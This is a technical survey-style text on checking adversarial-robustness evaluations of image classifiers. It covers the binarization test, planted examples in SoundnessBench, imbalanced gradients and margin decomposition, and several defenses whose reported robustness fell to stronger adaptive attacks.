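Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor $f^*$, which is every layer except the last, and a linear output layer that turns the features into logits. The binarization test keeps the first part and replaces the second. For each test image $x_c$, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Sample many random points well inside the budget and one or more points exactly on its edge.
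2. Run all the points, and $x_c$ itself, through $f^*$ to get their features.
3. Train a new linear layer $g$ with two classes, one for $x_c$ and the inner points and one for the edge points. If $g$ can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the weights of $g$ so that its logits cover the same range as the original model's.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$, starting from $x_c$.

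Since $h$ puts $x_c$ in the first class and every edge point in the second, each edge point is an adversarial example for $x_c$. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds any adversarial example within the budget, and the pass mark is 0.95.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images. For most defenses, they sampled 999 inner points within 95% of the perturbation budget and planted one edge point by moving every pixel by the full $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. A linear layer can separate one point from 1,000 others whenever that point lies outside their convex hull, which is common when there are hundreds of features.

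The attack passes if it finds any input that $h$ puts in the second class, whether or not it is the planted point. If the features were a linear function of the pixels, even FGSM would always pass. A failure therefore means the features are too non-linear for the attack, or the attack has bad settings or a bug.

Step 4 matters because large logits alone can make an attack fail, as they did on the distilled and ballot networks, where the gradient rounded to zero. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a network with weights and activations limited to $+1$ and $-1$ had logits about four times as large as those of comparable networks. If the new output layer had ordinary logits, an attack that fails on the real defense could pass the test without facing this obstacle.

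### Measuring how hard the test is

The planted point could be so easy to find that any attack would pass. With the settings above, its straight-line distance from the image is about 1.8 times that of a typical inner point, so the new layer might just learn to recognise strong noise. Almost any random corner of the allowed region would then fool it.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random attack on each modified classifier. The attack tests 200 random points inside the budget and 200 at the corners, and its success rate measures how easy the test is. They report that adding the corner points raised this rate significantly, which fits the idea that the new layer partly detects noise.

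The main way to adjust the test's difficulty is to move the decision boundary. Suppose the new layer gives the highest-scoring inner point a score of 2 and the planted point a score of 3. Any cutoff between the two separates them. A cutoff of 2.1 leaves a large adversarial region, while 2.999 leaves a tiny one around the planted point and perhaps others elsewhere. The experiments used a setting of 0.999, which corresponds to the cutoff of 2.999. Adding inner points also makes the test harder, while adding planted points makes it easier.

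An easy version of the test wouldn't have separated three attacks on one of the thirteen defenses, which restricts the space of a network's hidden features. The PGD attack originally used to evaluate this defense left 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD left 8.16%, and FAB, another gradient-based attack in AutoAttack, left 0.71%. As the cutoff moved closer to the planted point, the test scores of PGD and APGD fell along with the random attack's success rate, but FAB's score stayed at 1.0.

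The opposite mistake is to make the test harder than the real defense, so that even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds on almost every image. The attack passes only if its success rate is then substantially higher than the random attack's.

This procedure relies heavily on the evaluator's judgement, because it sets no required gap between the success rates of the attack and random search, and the person choosing the settings usually wants the defense to look robust. An attack with a success rate of 0.97 passes even when random search reaches 0.60, but the test was mostly easy. Reporting both rates at several difficulty settings would let readers judge how hard the test was.

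### Defenses that reject suspicious inputs

Some defenses add a detector that rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial, so an attack has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. In the regular version of the test, the evaluator leaves the detector unchanged and redraws each edge point until the detector accepts it. This guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. Some attacks imitate the features of an ordinary image from another class, so the evaluator also provides accepted reference points outside the budget and trains the new layer to put them in the second class.

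However, the detector was built for the original classification task and may rarely reject anything in the new one, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass the test. The inverted version prevents this by reversing the detector's decision. The planted points are now ones that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an input that is both misclassified and rejected. A sound attack has to pass both versions.

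The two versions together are good at catching attacks that ignore the detector. Suppose such an attack always fools the classifier. It succeeds in the regular test when the detector accepts its output and in the inverted test when the detector rejects it. If the detector behaves similarly in both tests, the two scores add up to about 1, so they can't both reach 0.95.

### Eleven failures in thirteen evaluations

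Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, three of them with detectors. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two themselves:

| Defense | Score of original attack | Score of new attack | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, new |
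|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum training guided by a teacher network | 0.04 | 1.0 | 60.15% | 1% or less |
| ML-LOO, a detector based on feature attribution | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | 0.99 | 99% | below 12% |

In the first case, the evaluation code had not frozen the batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals using averages. These averages should stay fixed after training, but they kept changing, so the model behaved differently during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. They report only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. The test exposed a bad evaluation, but the main fault they found was a bug rather than gradient masking.

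The original attack on ML-LOO ignored the detector. Its two scores add up to 0.89, close to the sum that the argument above implies for such an attack. The new attack also matches the features of an ordinary image so that the detector accepts the adversarial example.

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. One was for EMPIR, an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision. Its attack moved each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label. On an image that the model already misclassified, this could correct the mistake and make the defense look better. The test can't catch this error because the modified classifier labels every starting image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are always the same.

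The other was for feature scatter, a form of adversarial training. The random attack succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't lower this rate even with 9,999 inner points. If every image were equally easy to attack, a 75% chance of success in 400 draws would mean about one random point in 290 was adversarial. By their own procedure, this result is better called inconclusive than a pass. The gap is unfortunate because feature scatter was one of the two defenses whose robust accuracy PGD most overstated in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The test did flag the original evaluation of adversarial interpolation, the second of those defenses.

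Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had greatly reduced the defenses' robust accuracy. These failures may well be correct, because an attack can refute a robustness claim and still miss adversarial examples. The researchers who designed one of the attacks had said that it could be stronger, and two others came from AutoAttack and weren't adapted to the defense.

All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the 11 of 13 here, like Auto-ART's 11 of 12, is only a detection rate. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 98%. Nine of the thirteen improved attacks passed the test, which suggests that strong attacks usually can, but the study includes no evaluations already known to be accurate.

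### Planted examples and real ones

Failing a reasonably tuned test is strong evidence that the attack is too weak. Passing is weaker evidence that the attack is strong enough, because the real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. To cross a real decision boundary, an attack has to move the image's features from one class's region to another's. In the test, it only has to move them about as far as one noisy copy differs from the others, so it might pass and still get stuck before reaching a real boundary.

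In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed that planted examples can be extremely hard to find. They planted the examples to test verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network has no adversarial example within a given budget. Verifiers often run a quick attack first, so the examples had to be ones that this attack would miss. Zhou and colleagues note that the examples in the binarization test weren't designed to be hard for strong attacks to find.

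Their method trains the whole network, not just its last layer. One part of the loss makes the network misclassify each planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin made the point easier to find. The other part is adversarial training, which removes adversarial examples that PGD can find elsewhere. To keep the network from losing robustness to earlier attacks, they trained on perturbations from the latest 300 rounds.

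Of 260 adversarial examples planted in 26 small networks, 206 were found by neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. In one network with 25 inputs and a budget of 0.5, the planted examples were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. If the adversarial region extended no farther than that in any direction, it would fill roughly one part in $10^{82}$ of the allowed region.

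These networks show that an attack can be very thorough by current standards and still miss adversarial examples that certainly exist. The networks are tiny and learned random labels, so they don't show that adversarial examples are this hard to find in real defenses. If a binarization test planted examples this hard to find, nearly every attack would fail, and the test couldn't help the evaluator choose between attacks. The planted examples have to fall somewhere between the two extremes of difficulty, but the evaluator doesn't know how hard the real defense's examples are to find.

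### What the new output layer removes

Replacing the output layer also removes any gradient masking that came from it. Rescaling the logits preserves only one cause of masking, their size. The JPEG defense that Pintor and colleagues re-examined had an extra reverse sigmoid layer at its output that made its gradients misleading. If an evaluator replaced everything after the feature extractor with a plain linear layer, an attack could pass the test and still fail on the real defense. Keeping such extra layers on top of the linear layer would avoid this.

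Some attacks also need to be modified when there are only two classes. For example, the DLR loss in AutoAttack needs the same modification as it did for the two-class ballot networks. And because there is only one wrong class, the test can't reveal that an attack chooses its target class badly.

Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to two defenses that use something other than one linear output layer. For an ensemble of output layers, they trained an ensemble of two-class layers. For a classifier that picks the nearest of several fixed points, they assigned one fixed point to the inner samples and another to the planted one, then retrained the layer that maps features to those points. A nearest-neighbour classifier would need a similar change. The researchers doubt that the test can work for every architecture, and give the example of classifiers that compare how likely an image is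 under several generative models. They recommend that developers of unusual defenses design their own active tests.

### Later uses and a missing control

Zhang and colleagues used the binarization test in their 2024 re-evaluation of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defense. The attack originally used to evaluate the defense passed on only 60% of images. Their own first attack ran in several stages and mistakenly measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could be up to ten times too large. This error makes planted examples easier to find, so the attack would pass the test unless separate code checked the distance. In the corrected version, they saved the adversarial examples to disk and checked them against the original image and defense with a second script.

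Researchers who test verifiers have adopted planted examples more widely. SoundnessBench exposed false proofs by three well-known verifiers. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors in two of them to a shared software package that mishandled some average-pooling layers, and its developers fixed the bug. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in the competition's version of SoundnessBench has a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably means a bug. The original benchmark also included images without planted examples, so developers couldn't assume every claim was false.

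*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark with known answers of both kinds. It turns 50 logic formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't into small networks, so it can catch a verifier that misses a counterexample or reports a false one. The binarization test includes only cases where an adversarial example exists. A matching control for attacks would use images for which a verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. Any reported success on those images would reveal an error, such as the oversized perturbations in Zhang and colleagues' first attack.

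## Imbalanced gradients and the defenses that pass all five checks

A gradient can be correct, smooth and far from zero and still lead an attack away from the adversarial examples. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found several adversarially trained defenses where this happens and showed that four of them pass all five checks. One is adversarial interpolation, whose original evaluation failed the binarization test. The figures below come from the study's final version, *Imbalanced gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

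### How one logit can steer the attack

Many attacks try to raise the margin loss,

$$\ell(x) = z_{\max}(x) - z_y(x),$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit among the other classes. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of $z_{\max}$ plus the gradient of $-z_y$. If the two point in opposite directions, the larger one decides where the attack goes, even if only the smaller one leads to an adversarial example. Ma and colleagues call this situation imbalanced gradients.

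Their illustration has a single input $x$, which starts at 0, a budget of 2, and two classes, of which the first is correct. Here is a version with made-up logits:

| $x$ | $z_1$ (correct class) | $z_2$ | Loss, $z_2 - z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| -1 | 3.8 | 2.0 | -1.8 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | -2.0 |
| +1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | -1.3 |
| +2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | -1.0 |

Suppose that at $x = 0$, a small move to the right lowers $z_1$ at a rate of 0.9 and $z_2$ at a rate of 0.4. The loss then rises at a rate of 0.5, so the attack goes right. The loss keeps rising until the attack reaches the edge of the budget at +2, where the model is still correct. The adversarial example is at -2. An attack that maximized only $z_2$ would have gone left and found it, although $z_1$ also rises in that direction.

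A plot of the loss during this failed attack would look healthy, because the loss climbs and then levels off at the edge of the budget. Ma and colleagues saw something similar in a real network trained with adversarial interpolation, where the margin loss stayed flat in the direction that lowers $z_y$ and rose steeply in the opposite direction.

To measure the conflict in an image with many pixels, they defined the gradient imbalance ratio (GIR). It uses only the pixels where the gradients of the two terms have opposite signs. Let $S_1$ be the pixels where the gradient of $z_{\max}$ is larger and $S_2$ those where the gradient of $-z_y$ is larger. Then

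$$r_1 = \sum_{i \in S_1}\Big|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\Big|, \qquad r_2 = \sum_{i \in S_2}\Big|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\Big|, \qquad \mathrm{GIR} = \max\Big(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big).$$

For example, take three pixels where $z_{\max}$ has the gradient $(0.1, -0.2, 0.5)$ and $-z_y$ has the gradient $(-0.7, 0.5, -0.3)$. The loss gradient is their sum, $(-0.6, 0.3, 0.2)$. The second term dominates the first two pixels, so $r_2 = 0.9$, and the first term dominates the third, so $r_1 = 0.2$. The ratio is 4.5, while a balanced gradient would have a ratio of 1.

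### Five clean checks on four defenses

Ma and colleagues ran the five checks on four CIFAR-10 defenses, all forms of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs the labels as well as the images, and sensible adversarial training stops perturbing an image once its loss passes a threshold. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defense | FGSM | PGD | Unbounded PGD | Transfer | SPSA | Random |
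|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 23.06% | 27.52% | 100% | 10.89% | 24.80% | 0% |
| Feature scatter | 22.60% | 31.36% | 100% | 11.11% | 28.20% | 0% |
| Bilateral | 28.90% | 39.05% | 100% | 9.23% | 36.00% | 0% |
| Sensible | 27.29% | 40.14% | 100% | 9.90% | 37.90% | 0% |

None of the five warning signs appears, yet PGD greatly overstates the robust accuracy of all four defenses:

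| Defense | PGD, 100 steps | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scatter | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

Ma and colleagues designed the margin decomposition attack for imbalanced gradients. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack either raises $z_{\max}$ or lowers $z_y$, switching between the two at each restart. The other 80 steps use the full margin loss. The step size begins at twice the budget and then shrinks, so early steps can cross the whole allowed region.

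PGD beats FGSM because the poor direction is steady, so more steps in that direction still raise the loss. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD can eventually lower $z_y$ enough that the model predicts another class. Ma and colleagues also count the unbounded run as passing the budget check, but they report no budgets between 8/255 and 255/255, where accuracy might have fallen suspiciously slowly.

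For random sampling, they drew 100,000 points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed. For the adversarial interpolation defense, AutoAttack's results imply that about half of such images have adversarial examples. The 100 million draws included none, as one would expect if the adversarial regions are small.

The transfer attack hardly worked. Its 10.89% success rate against adversarial interpolation includes the 9.75% of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. Ma and colleagues used normally trained surrogates, which are a poor choice against an adversarially trained target. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that feature scatter had 89.0% accuracy on PGD examples from a normally trained network and 80.0% on those from an adversarially trained network. But even the better surrogate did worse than white-box PGD, so the defense would still have passed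 the check.

### Why SPSA fails too

SPSA can get around a gradient that is missing or wrong, but these defenses have a usable, correct gradient. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss accurately and follows it in the same poor direction as PGD.

Ma and colleagues confirmed this by giving SPSA the split loss from margin decomposition, with the same batch size and number of iterations:

| Defense | SPSA | SPSA with split loss | White-box PGD |
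|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 24.80% | 40.30% | 27.52% |
| Feature scatter | 28.20% | 45.60% | 31.36% |
| Sensible | 37.90% | 48.80% | 40.14% |

With the split loss, the black-box attack beats white-box PGD on all three defenses, so all three fail the check. Comparing PGD with ordinary SPSA tests whether the computed gradient is sound, but can't reveal that the loss guides the attack poorly. Attacks that maximize the same loss, or different losses with the same dominant term, fail for the same reason. PGD here used cross-entropy, which also contains $-z_y$, and on the imbalanced models it did about as well as an attack on $-z_y$ alone.

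The margin loss is a valid objective in principle. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that its maximum within the budget is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. The problem is its slope near the image, so a black-box attack that ignores slopes can do better. In Croce and Hein's tests of adversarial interpolation, Square left 66.88% accuracy and APGD with cross-entropy left 71.40%. On feature scatter, the figures were 59.12% and 64.42%. If Ma and colleagues had used Square, the black-box check would have flagged both defenses. It would probably still have missed sensible adversarial training, on which Square left 61.30% and APGD left 56.64%.

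More computation on the same loss barely helps the attack. PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts lowered the accuracy of adversarial interpolation from 72.48% to 71.64%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, gave an accuracy of 73.25%.

### Label smoothing as a cause

Adversarial interpolation, feature scatter and bilateral adversarial training all use label smoothing, which trains the classifier to give the correct class a probability of, for example, 0.9 instead of 1, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other classes. Ma and colleagues suspect that this makes the logits of the wrong classes nearly equal and less sensitive to the input. The gradient of $z_{\max}$ then becomes small, and the gradient of $-z_y$ dominates.

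*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) proposed label smoothing as a defense, arguing that smaller differences between the logits' gradients force an attacker to use a larger perturbation. But smoothing also brings the logits closer together, so the attacker has a smaller gap to close. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that smoothing stops most gradient-based attacks without giving stable robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined label smoothing with FGSM training and a larger random start to build a defense that deliberately masks its gradients.

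Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without smoothing to isolate the effect. The middle column below shows margin decomposition using the full margin loss instead of the split loss.

| Training | PGD | Full margin loss | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 7.87% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Adversarial | 47.25% | 48.47% | 46.31% |
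| Adversarial, with smoothing | 48.67% | 48.37% | 46.60% |

Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 7.87 points on the ordinary network, and almost none of that gain was real. On the adversarially trained network, it raised accuracy by 1.42 points under PGD and 0.29 under margin decomposition. (The earlier version of the study had reported a gain of 5.83 points under PGD and a small loss under margin decomposition.)

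This is good evidence that smoothing inflates PGD's results, but weaker evidence that imbalance is the reason. On the ordinary network with smoothing, the full margin loss did almost as well as the split loss, so most of the improvement over PGD must come from the change of loss or the larger steps. On the adversarially trained network, splitting the loss gained 2.16 points without smoothing and 1.77 with it. If smoothing had made the imbalance much worse, the gain should have been larger with smoothing. The gradient imbalance ratio rose with smoothing, though adversarial training largely suppressed the effect.

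The ratio is also a poor predictor of how much PGD overestimates robustness. MART, a form of adversarial training that gives misclassified images more weight, has a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training. Yet accuracy under PGD exceeds accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.9 points on MART and by 26.4 on sensible adversarial training. Ma and colleagues explain that the ratio describes the gradient only where the attack starts, and the imbalance can shrink within a few steps. A high ratio is a reason to try an attack with another loss, but measuring the ratio can't replace running that attack.

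### A noisy network that also passes

Randomness can also let a defense that masks gradients pass all five checks. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds random noise inside a network in amounts set by training. PNI's developers had reported that it passes the five checks.

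Popovic and colleagues added PNI to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255. Noise in the weights raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they used EOT to average 25 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 of their comparisons, which covered several kinds of noise, two perturbation budgets and a vision transformer.

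Noise this mild weakens the gradient without destroying it, so PGD can still beat FGSM, and a large enough budget can still produce complete success. SPSA doesn't provide an independent comparison because the noise disturbs its queries as well. Popovic and colleagues rely on the developers' results for the five checks, so the passing results and the broken networks come from different experiments. They recommend adding EOT to the list but concede that the expanded list may still not cover every case.

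### Comparing losses and target classes

EOT wouldn't help against imbalanced gradients, because averaging doesn't change a deterministic gradient. Changing the loss helps, and so does targeting each wrong class in turn. The table shows robust accuracy for two of the four defenses, with standard adversarial training as a control.

| Attack | Adversarial interpolation | Feature scatter | Standard adversarial training |
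|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 73.05% | 69.35% | 45.32% |
| Margin loss, nine targets | 66.30% | 43.37% | 44.67% |
| DLR, no target | 52.87% | 51.82% | 46.85% |
| DLR, nine targets | 37.53% | 37.29% | 44.52% |
| Margin decomposition, nine targets | 37.54% | 36.72% | 44.49% |

Using the ordinary margin loss with nine targets exposed feature scatter but left adversarial interpolation at 66.30% robust accuracy. Combining DLR with nine targets exposed both. Results from the five attacks differ by at most 2.4 points on the control, but by 35.5 points on adversarial interpolation. A large spread between losses is therefore a useful warning sign, and checking for it only requires rerunning the attack with different losses.

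DLR's formula suggests why it copes better. As long as the model is correct, $z_y$ is the largest logit. If $z_{\pi_2}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the second and third largest, the weight that DLR's gradient gives to $z_y$, relative to $z_{\pi_2}$, is

$$\frac{z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_3}}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

In the margin loss, this ratio is always 1. In DLR, with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.4, it is $0.1/1.6$, or about 0.06, so DLR almost ignores the term that misleads the other attacks. Label smoothing makes the ratio small by pushing the wrong classes' logits together. When these logits are nearly equal, the runner-up is also a poor indicator of which class is easiest to reach, which may be why separate targets help.

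Ma and colleagues describe another test, running PGD on $z_{\max}$ alone. Dropping half of the loss should weaken the attack, and it did on standard adversarial training, but it strengthened the attack on the four imbalanced defenses.

AutoAttack uses the targeted version of the DLR attack, and Croce and Hein had already used the ensemble to cut the reported accuracy of adversarial interpolation from 68.7% to 36.45%. But on XCiT-S, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, margin decomposition alone reduced accuracy to 40.26%, compared with 41.78% for AutoAttack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes measuring the margin between probabilities instead of logits, and reports that this beats earlier single attacks.

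Reliance on one loss remains a problem. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still describes PGD with cross-entropy as often overestimating robustness. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) presents a training method that targets the cross-entropy gradient, but the method stayed weak under APGD with DLR. Adding a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term that keeps outputs consistent substantially improved the DLR result. The variance penalty pushes logits together much as label smoothing does, so the improvement needs testing with a split loss and several targets before it counts as robustness.

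## Defenses that reported clean checks and fell to adaptive attacks

Many papers that propose a defense include a short section arguing that it doesn't mask its gradients. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) included one, titled "Identifying Obfuscated Gradients", in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. They covered four of the five checks, all except random sampling, and reported no warning sign. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a released model with this defense and measured a robust accuracy of 0.28%.

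A clean report can mislead because the evaluators used a weak attack, skipped the check that would have exposed the problem, or misread a warning. Sometimes they did everything reasonably well and the checks still missed it.

### Ten short steps

The hidden-space defense trains a network to keep classes apart in its hidden layers as well as at its output. At several depths, the training loss pulls an image's features towards the centre of its own class and pushes them away from the centres of other classes. If the classes are far enough apart, a small change to the image shouldn't move its features into another class's region. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.03, with and without additional adversarial training.

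| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-space defense | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% | 76.4% |
| With adversarial training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 88.8% |

In Mustafa and colleagues' results, PGD beats FGSM, and the white-box attack beats the transfer attack. They also plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget for the network without adversarial training and reported that accuracy fell to zero. Their adaptive attack, which used the class centres in its loss, lowered the 46.7% accuracy only to 44.75%.

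All this evidence depends on a PGD attack with ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts halfway to the wrong edge of the budget can only get halfway to the right edge, even if every step moves it in the right direction. This attack still lowered accuracy more than FGSM and the transferred examples did, because FGSM is even weaker and the transferred examples came from a normally trained VGG-19, a standard image classifier. Examples made on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 71.72%, compared with 88.8% for VGG-19, but this was still well above the white-box result.

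The 46.7% and the 0.28% may describe different networks. Croce and Hein give 32.32% as the reported accuracy of the model they tested, and its accuracy without an attack, 89.16%, matches neither network in the table. Even so, a drop from 32.32% to 0.28% is a nearly complete loss of accuracy under attack.

The evaluation needed a better white-box attack. A better black-box attack wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Square left 33.91% accuracy on this model, slightly more than the 32.32% from the original evaluation, so the white-box attack would still have looked stronger. APGD, with 100 steps and the ordinary cross-entropy loss, left 8.16%. That accounts for about three quarters of the overestimate, and it means that the model's gradients were mostly usable. The claim that the defense doesn't obfuscate gradients may therefore be largely correct, but it doesn't support the reported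 accuracy, because a network with good gradients can also withstand an attack that stops too early.

Ensemble Diversity combines several networks trained to differ. Its evaluation used an attack with ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues improved that attack one setting at a time, at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and running 250 lowered it to 10%. Attacking each image three times lowered it to 7%. For the images still classified correctly, they switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered accuracy to 0%.

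The original results contained two hints that none of the five checks covers. The ensemble appeared more robust than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network (30.4% versus 27.8% at a budget of 0.02). PGD also tended to do worse with a random starting point than without one, although random starts usually help.

An attack can also be too weak because it doesn't suit the defense. ME-Net drops random pixels from an image and reconstructs it before classifying it. Its developers tested it with SPSA and the Boundary Attack, but randomness hampers both. Their white-box attack used BPDA with several restarts but didn't average the gradient over the random masks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step, which lowered accuracy from 35% to 15% on the standard version and from 50% to 32% on the adversarially trained one. The same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial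 training alone. Adding ME-Net probably lowered accuracy because training used the weak attack too, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

The evaluation of DRIFT in 2025 had a similar problem, because its main attacks averaged too few gradients.

### A missing query attack

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed a defense that breaks the gradient on purpose. In each layer, the network keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

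$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf{y},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, a layer with values $(0.9, 0.50, 0.49, 0.1)$ outputs $(0.9, 0.50, 0, 0)$. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the layer outputs $(0.9, 0, 0.51, 0)$. Over many layers, such switches make the network's output jump. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction, it stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again as the input changed by no more than 0.1%. The gradient gives the slope within a flat piece but doesn't capture the jump at its end.

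The developers knew that white-box attacks would struggle, so the black-box check mattered most. For that check, they ran only transfer attacks, computed on an independently trained copy of the network, and called this the strongest kind of black-box attack. But networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they are trained from different random weights. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. The highest claim they examined for this defense was 50.0%.

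*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the transfer test weak and notes that it omitted an attacker who has the training data and can query the model. The paper studies this defense further because, if the claims made for it held, it would be the first to stop both white-box and black-box attacks by masking gradients.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first ran PGD against the defense for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then smoothed out the jumps in the loss by estimating the average gradient around each point from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the perturbation budget. An attack of 100 such steps needs two million perturbed inputs per image. It reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% on the plain network and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

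A much cheaper test would have been enough to reject the original figures. On another network with this defense, Croce and Hein obtained these results at a budget of 0.031:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| Original evaluation | 52.4% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, DLR with nine targets | 32.34% |
| Square, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

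Square, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy almost 12 points further than the best gradient-based attack, the classic sign of masking. FAB found no adversarial examples. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so AutoAttack's standard settings exposed the masking but still overstated robustness.

### A warning read as a pass

Verma and Swami's defense, published in 2019, is based on error-correcting codes. It assigns each class a string of zeros and ones, and trains each network in an ensemble to predict one position in the string. It then picks the class whose string is closest to the combined predictions. An attacker who fools a few networks shouldn't be able to change the result, because the remaining positions still match the correct class best.

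Their paper plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and concluded that the method had "genuine robustness" and didn't rely on gradient masking, because accuracy dropped quickly towards zero. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, however, accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image solid grey, which alone should have limited accuracy to 10% on ten balanced classes. The evaluators had run the right check, but they considered only that the curve fell and missed the clear warning in its final value.

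The cause was numerical instability. The code squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, and applied a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Each operation is differentiable, but the combination is unstable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and attacked with a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They then targeted each wrong class separately, with five random starts per target, and counted a success at any step of the run. This reduced accuracy to below 5%, compared with the 57% the paper had reported.

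### A careful evaluation with the wrong loss

Asymmetrical adversarial training is the strongest case against trusting the checks, because its original evaluation was good. The defense trains one detector per class to give high scores to images of that class and, through adversarial training, low scores to perturbed images of other classes. One version uses the detectors to screen the output of an ordinary classifier. Another picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the input if that score is low.

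The developers attacked the detectors in isolation, designed an adaptive attack on the whole defense, and showed that an unbounded attack on a detector produces recognizable images of its class. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues write that they initially expected the defense to resist their own attacks.

The weakness was in the loss. For the version that picks the highest score, the attack maximized

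$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \ne y} h_i(x'),$$

where $h_i$ is the score from the detector for class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. Suppose the correct detector gives a score of 3 and the best wrong one a score of 1. If the attack raises these to 6 and 4, the loss rises from 1 to 4, but the model still chooses the correct class. Even a perfect optimizer could maximize this loss without producing an adversarial example.

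As with imbalanced gradients, comparing attacks that share the same loss can't expose this fault, and neither can longer runs or random restarts.

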